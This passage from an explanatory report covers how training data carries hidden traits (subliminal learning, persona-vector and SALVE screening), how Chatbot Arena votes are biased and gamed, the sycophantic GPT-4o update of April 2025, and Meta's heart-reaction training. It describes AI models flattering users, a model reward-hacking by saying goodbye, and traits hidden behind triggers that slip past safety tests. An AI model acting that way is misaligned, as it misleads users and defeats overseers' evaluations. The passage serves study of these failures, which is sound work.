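Here $n_p$ is the number of examples from the biased teacher, $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with 5,000 biased examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to 76%, while adding 100,000 clean examples of an unrelated task leaves it at 3%.

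The experiments used small models and mostly one artificial trigger, but the same effect could arise by accident. When a student learns from several specialist teachers, as in many recipes from 2026, each teacher's subject could act as the trigger. If the coding teacher had an unwanted trait, the other teachers' data might confine it to programming questions, where a general safety test would miss it. Training a test model on a suspicious batch alone could also make the batch look safe when it isn't.

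### Ordinary text, preference pairs and probabilities

Few developers would train on number lists, which are an extreme case, but everyday text can carry more than number lists can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive feelings about the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan transferred through normal-looking text, even between model families. Feng and colleagues describe related experiments in which the preference still transferred after a language model was given the subject to look for and removed even subtle hints of it.

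This may be a different effect. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that such texts keep faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot. These traces of meaning would explain why a model from another family can learn the preference from the texts. The result for a developer is much the same, because the trait still got through a filter that looked thorough.

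Preference data can carry a trait even when no new text is written. If someone selects pairs from an ordinary dataset because their labels happen to agree with a hidden leaning, each pair can look harmless while the selection as a whole teaches that leaning. A judge with a consistent leaning might have a similar effect unintentionally in a dataset such as UltraFeedback, though the pairs in these experiments were selected on purpose.

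Traits can also transfer through on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues removed any student-written text that mentioned the animal, yet the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities still favoured animal words at many positions in the filtered text. When the team left animal names out of the loss in one version of the method, the transfer shrank sharply. Developers who use this method therefore have to consider the teacher's probabilities as well as the text.

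### Screening data through the model itself

If reading the data isn't enough, a developer can examine how a model responds to it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one such screen in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and researchers find it much as Blank and colleagues found theirs. To screen a dataset, they compare each training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt:

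$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A high value predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Applying the same calculation to each example shows which ones to remove. In real chat data, after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed a trait, this method still found others that strengthened it.

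However, the developer has to choose the traits in advance, and is unlikely to think of testing for a love of owls. It is also unclear how well the screen works on number lists, because a trait's effect on any one example is very small and may become visible only after it accumulates over training.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) try to recover the teacher's hidden prompt so that they don't have to guess the trait. If a teacher wrote the data under a certain system prompt, on average no other prompt makes the same model predict that data better. So they search for the prompt that gives the lowest loss on the data, without changing the model's weights.

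The SALVE method replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset well. The vectors aren't readable, so SALVE prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. It samples many sentences, keeps those that lower the loss most, and builds the prompt sentence by sentence.

Of 20 prompts recovered from number lists generated by teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 included the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also has the model put its vectors into words got 17 of 20 right, while searches that adjusted the text directly never produced the animal's name.

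SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had hardly changed the student. Hu and colleagues then changed how they trained the students, and two Llama models that had seemed immune picked up the preference. So a failed transfer doesn't show that a dataset is free of hidden traits.

SALVE also worked on preference pairs. When the pairs had been selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment, it usually recovered a prompt that revealed the trait in at least one of three attempts, even with a different model from the one that had selected the pairs. Random pairs almost always produced generic prompts. But the recovered text can include invented details, such as unrelated remarks about carbohydrates in a sycophantic prompt. A short prompt also can't express everything a student might learn. None of the prompts that Dubiński and colleagues tried could reproduce their students' skills, so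 SALVE would probably miss such skills.

### Why origin matters as well as content

Filters and these newer screens both miss some cases, so a developer also needs to know the data's source. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* suggests that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and training data came from and how they were created.

In practice that means recording which model wrote each example, what prompt it was given, which model selected or graded the example, and which base model each of these models came from. If a teacher later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can use these records to find every example it wrote, selected or graded, including answers that look perfect.

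Hidden transfer is less likely when the teacher and student have different base models, as when DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama students on R1's reasoning. The specialist teachers of 2026 are usually checkpoints of the student's own base model, and they supply probabilities as well as text. Researchers have found the strongest effects under these conditions, so a fault in one of those teachers is more likely to reach the student.

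## Chatbot Arena: users vote between two answers

In the datasets described so far, models wrote most of the answers and made most of the judgements, but Chatbot Arena gets its judgements from the public. The website began in spring 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later called LMArena, and is now a company named Arena. Its main purpose is to rank chatbots, but developers also use its conversations and votes for post-training.

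*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can send as many further messages as they like before voting for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model, but it gives each chatbot one score instead of scoring every answer. It reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Two chatbots that were never paired can still be compared through their results against shared opponents.

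### What developers get from the site

The first release, in 2023, contained conversations and their votes. The August 2024 battle log is much larger, with 1.8 million votes, but has no prompts or answers. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard starting that July, but at most a portion of the text. The votes alone are enough to check the ranking, but training a reward model also requires the prompt and both answers.

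Companies with models on the site can get more. Under the same policy, a company testing an unreleased model received a sample of up to 20% of the votes and could also ask for conversations that included its own model's answers. A company that runs its model on its own servers already sees every prompt the site sends to that model.

A dataset from October 2026 shows how such votes become training data. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons in which a user asked for a website or game, tried out two versions and chose one. They removed ties, pairs with nearly identical code, pages that failed to build, and votes from users who spent less than 60 seconds or more than 10 minutes with the results. The lower limit excludes people who barely looked, and the upper one probably excludes people who left the page open. The team released 6,390 of the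 pairs.

They trained the reward model on 20,160 earlier pairs, which they kept private. With only the code as input, it predicted users' choices in the newer set 68.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70.2% when the input also included a recording of an AI agent clicking through each site.

The team then used reward models to train a website-building model with reinforcement learning. When a reward model is given only code, the trained model tends to write more and more code. Training with a reward model given only the recordings produced websites of similar quality, with 35.7% less growth in code length and a build failure rate 7.2 percentage points lower. It also raised the win rate against the original model by 6.7 points. The votes were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from whether the reward model was given the code or the recordings.

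### Who votes and what they ask

By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Of the conversations, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Automatic sorting grouped the prompts into 600 topic clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

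*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The paper also cites a count of topics in 33,000 released conversations, which found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

Many prompts are repeats. In nearly 200,000 single-turn conversations from late 2024 and early 2025, removing exact and near duplicates cut about 20% of the prompts on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with one month's prompts therefore has part of the next month's test. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its filter for very common prompts in July 2025, and this filter removes around 10% of votes.

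About a third of the prompts are hard by the site's own criteria, but only 5.5% qualified as expert-level when the site introduced that category in November 2025. So the data probably represents what curious people type into a free chatbot better than professional work.

### How far to trust a vote

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the battles without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

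| GPT-4 Turbo against | Voters agree with expert 1 | Voters agree with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no single right answer.

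These figures are weaker evidence of vote quality than they appear, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in every battle. The experts gave it win rates of 82.5% to 89.4%. Ties aside, someone who always voted for GPT-4 Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts more often than the real voters did. The test also doesn't measure how reliable the votes are when two models are close in quality, which is when a ranking depends on them most.

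Agreement between voters is harder to measure because an ordinary battle gets only one vote. Rankings calculated separately for very active users differ sharply from the overall ranking, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste. A single reward model trained on everyone's votes averages those tastes.

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no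 trend in 2024.

Preferences from different months seem roughly comparable, but a "both are bad" label from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024. A developer who pools these labels as examples of bad answers for training would be mixing two standards.

Some votes may also be dishonest. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that dropping a handful of preferences can change which model ranks first, so a few fake votes could matter too. The operators limit how many votes each IP address can cast per day, screen for bots, and delay results so they can fix problems by hand. In an early trial on 50 users, the stricter setting of their test for abnormal voters caught 13 of 25 and wrongly flagged one normal user. In September 2025 they added a filter that removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. They also discard conversations in which someone tries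 to make a model reveal its name, which account for just under 4% of votes.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024 users wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether style was the reason by adding it to the ranking formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

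Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, and each $z_k$ measures how the answers differ in one feature, such as length. The weight $\gamma_k$ shows how much that feature affects votes. The length difference is divided by the two answers' total length, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before scaling, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time between two equally good models. Without length in the formula, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

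An advantage of 56% to 44% sounds modest, but many models were close together, so correcting for it moved some of them a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Like other corrections for length, this one can be too strong. A model that works through a problem before answering writes more and is more often right, so the formula may attribute votes to length when they were due to the reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomised trials would be needed to separate the effects of length and reasoning.

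The corrected ranking seems to have been the default for chat by August 2025, since the changelog explains why a new search leaderboard would not use it. But the correction changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a reward model trained on the votes will learn to favour longer answers unless its developer makes a similar adjustment.

Tone also affects votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of that advantage may come from other differences between the answers. When the formula also included length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emojis was close to zero.

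The sample answers in that post show why tone is a poor guide to accuracy. The "very positive" answer, which includes emojis and a list of sources, is that James Dean owned a Doberman called Kirk, but the dog almost certainly belonged to William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk. The "very negative" answer is that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is correct.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

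Once a high rank brought a lot of publicity, companies had a reason to aim for votes. Singh and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena in 2025, using data on 2 million battles. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased variants privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. They found no privately tested variants from academic laboratories.

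Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the true value by luck alone, enough to raise the expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to 53%. Singh and colleagues showed the effect on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

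The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit noise if it may pick the best result. Their better argument is that the score moves back towards its true value as new votes arrive after release. They estimated the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, but these depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ. Their paper also gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20.

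If a developer picks the variant that voters really prefer, the gain lasts as new votes come in. The operators don't see this as a problem, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people. Whether they are right depends on how well votes track quality, and the checks on length and factual errors give some reason to doubt that votes track it well.

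The operators also denied favouring anyone. They said that their policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

The second complaint was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. The operators objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, but this is close to the combined 38.6% that Singh and colleagues estimated for the two open groups. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is fair for two companies to receive about as much data as all the open models together.

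To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training mixture. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
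|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, without any tuning of the training settings. The operators answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model as judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Rankings on the two have a 98.6% correlation for ordinary models, but that could change for models trained on Arena data.

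Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gain is specific to the Arena. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations did not raise MMLU scores in the Berkeley imitation experiments either. If the answers in the Arena data came from stronger chatbots, part of the gain comes from ordinary distillation, and only the rest from training on the kinds of questions visitors ask.

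### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The operators published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets.

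The style correction moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, so length and formatting, as the formula measures them, explain little of the gap between it and the other version, which ranked 32nd. The experimental version dropped further when the operators also corrected for tone and emojis. The remaining gap may come from habits that no formula measured, or from real differences in how well the two versions answered.

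Rank 32 probably understates the released model, too. The Decoder noted that scores were often very close and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index of other tests. It seems that the released Maverick was a decent model and that Meta had another version much better at winning votes.

### The rules in 2026

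Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and it now ranks coding, image generation and agents as well as chat. Arena has changed some of its rules since the Maverick episode. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a public score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the tested and released models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Arena treats scores based on anonymous testing as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. It no longer promises to publish every vote and says only that it releases a fraction of its data.

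Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and for the publication of every score. The policy includes neither. Companies can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and learn the results privately. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

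## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, who come to compare models, people who use ChatGPT usually want to get something done, and they only occasionally click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

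In a brief post in late April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it listed several possible causes and was less certain about them.

### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by repeating their post-training. The reinforcement learning stage combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

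The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither of OpenAI's posts compares versions of the model trained with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

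Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline and A/B results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

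The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

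OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

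### How a useful signal can tip the balance

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The honest one explains the main flaw, and the flattering one praises the plan. Training combines the main reward with the predicted thumbs rating, which has weight $w$:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

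| Answer | Main reward | Predicted thumbs | Total at $w=0.2$ | Total at $w=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The honest answer totals $0.8-0.3w$ and the flattering answer totals $0.6+0.3w$. The totals are equal at $w=1/3$, and training makes flattery more likely when the weight is higher than that.

Suppose that two teams each add a reward with a weight of 0.2, and that both rewards happen to score these answers the same way as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each team tests its own change and finds that the honest answer still scores higher. When OpenAI combines the two changes, the main reward keeps only 60% of the total weight, and the flattering answer scores higher. This would fit OpenAI's account that the changes looked fine individually.

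For most requests, the weighting of the rewards matters much less because the rewards agree. Code that doesn't run, for example, gets both a low main reward and a thumbs-down. The model's scores on mathematics and programming tests can therefore stay as high as before while its behaviour reverses on the minority of requests where the honest answer is unwelcome.

### Who clicks, and when

Few people rate answers, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 people find an answer useful and 100 find it wrong. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second rate it accordingly, the answer gets 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. More than half of its ratings are negative, although 90% of people found it useful. An equally good answer on a topic where satisfied people rate more often would look much better.

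A preference pair avoids part of this problem because one person compares two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so a reward model has to separate the answer's quality from the user's mood, the topic and the reason for clicking. Someone may click thumbs-up because the answer was correct, was kind, or broke a rule they wanted broken. A few people may rate dishonestly to change the model.

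Users also rate responses soon after reading them, sometimes before they can tell whether the advice was good. If the model praises a user's plan to leave a job, the user may click thumbs-up within seconds and regret the decision months later, but nobody goes back to change the rating. This hardly matters for a spreadsheet formula, which the user can test at once, but it matters a great deal for personal advice. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for such advice much more than they had a year earlier.

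### Sycophancy in preference data

About 18 months before the update, researchers at Anthropic had found that hired workers tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features in a logistic regression, like the one behind the Arena's style correction, to predict which answer the worker had chosen. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

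Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, and truthful answers also had an advantage. In the Arena's votes, one standard deviation of extra length gives an answer an edge of roughly 56% to 44%. Reinforcement learning can turn a small edge like this into a consistent tendency, because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher.

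In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was also the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, which is presumably easier than accepting a correction of one's own.

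Agreement isn't always a fault, because a user who is right deserves a yes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as sycophancy. They first measured how often people chose the more agreeable answer in three datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
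|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple claim that people reward flattery. But when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was +23.4 points in the Arena data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three datasets, Arena's is probably the closest to OpenAI's new reward, because Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, as people do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

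Most sycophancy may start before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after every stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model validates people who ask for advice, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions, OLMo 3 7B scored 52.9% before post-training, 83.9% after SFT and 87.9% after preference training.

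Some of the SFT examples came from stronger models that had themselves received preference training, so part of the sycophancy may have reached the students by distillation. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data lay further along a sycophancy direction in the model's activations than the rejected ones. The results don't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause of the sycophancy in April 2025, because OpenAI's earlier version of GPT-4o had also been through post-training and was noticeably less sycophantic than the update.

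Replacing users with a model judge would not remove the pressure toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges told to emphasize values such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to make the judges reward flattery. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down.

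Putting a matching profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

### Meta's Love reactions

A study from Meta reports the measurements that OpenAI's posts lack. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it in post-training.

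Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of answers, so the researchers built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% had one, to give the reward model enough to learn from. The model predicted very well how often users would click the heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three ways. The rewards for helpfulness and safety always had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

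| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative to a very small base. With the highest weight, the share of answers that received a heart rose from 0.100% to 0.128%. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

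The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The farewell didn't make the conversation pleasant, but the reward model still scored answers higher for including it. In one conversation, the most heavily trained model kept saying goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish.

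Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high enough. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.7 on the main reward would rule out the flattering answer no matter how much users liked it. This works only if flattering answers get low helpfulness scores. The heart model also gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset those scores.

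The team chose love reactions partly because they had some connection with longer-term behaviour. Among new users, a love-reaction rate 10 points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and users who return aren't necessarily better off, since they may return because the chatbot flatters them. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by return visits, it could end up still rewarding flattery, but more slowly.

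### Feedback in the user's own words

Users also give feedback without clicking anything, for example by asking for labels missing from a chart. From such a request, a developer can learn what was wrong with the response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M datasets. In the 109 conversations they read closely, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

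Users' praise was a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering a request it should have refused. Simply training models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones gave mixed results. Vicuna 7B, trained this way on the LMSYS data, dropped from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, the test built from real conversations.

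The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned models on the new answers. For Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score from 5.77 to 6.32 but lowered its WildBench score from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to add things the user didn't ask for may follow such requests less closely.

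Some of this noise may come from the method. On the closely read conversations, the automatic detector found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The complaints may also have been too specific to individual users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first answer wasn't wrong, and training on the complaint would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

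Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, removed complaints of this kind, which left about 48% of the feedback. They then had models revise the criticised answers with and without the feedback. The feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong model judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If judges overlook real corrections, earlier studies that relied on them may have underrated user feedback.

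The success rates need some caution, because a model that has read a complaint will do better at addressing it. The automatic check also agreed only weakly with a human reader on these real conversations. The evidence is stronger for errors the researchers planted, such as a deleted condition in a database command. On those, the check agreed well with people, and feedback raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%. The study tested only revisions, so it doesn't show that training a model on the feedback would improve it.

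The best reason to use feedback is that users bring real tasks, know what they wanted, and sometimes notice failures that neither a hired labeller nor a model judge would see. They also far outnumber the labellers any company could pay for. OpenAI still considers the thumbs useful after the incident, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback also helped expose the update's problems that weekend. Using ratings to find bad answers for people or programs to check is less risky than training a model to collect approval.

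### Consent to training on chats

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. OpenAI may train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opts out, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

If someone who has opted out of training rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A user who thinks they are rating one answer may therefore be giving OpenAI everything they wrote before it, including personal details they shared to get useful advice.

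Anthropic has a similar exception. It says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores rated conversations for up to five years, separates them from users' IDs and may train models on them. This also applies to business customers, although their administrators can switch off the rating buttons.

Anthropic changed its rules for unrated consumer chats in 2025. To keep using Claude, users had to decide by 8 October whether to allow training. Under *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users agree and 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting.

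Users can later opt out of having their chats used for training, but this applies only to future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that switching the setting off does not remove a person's chats from models already trained or from training already under way.

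## Two experiments on feedback from a small group of users

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users in general, so people noticed within days. Two studies examined faults that are harder to notice. In the first, a chatbot trained on user ratings learned to give harmful advice only to the few users who rewarded it. In the second, one user's dishonest ratings introduced false claims into a model that everyone shares.

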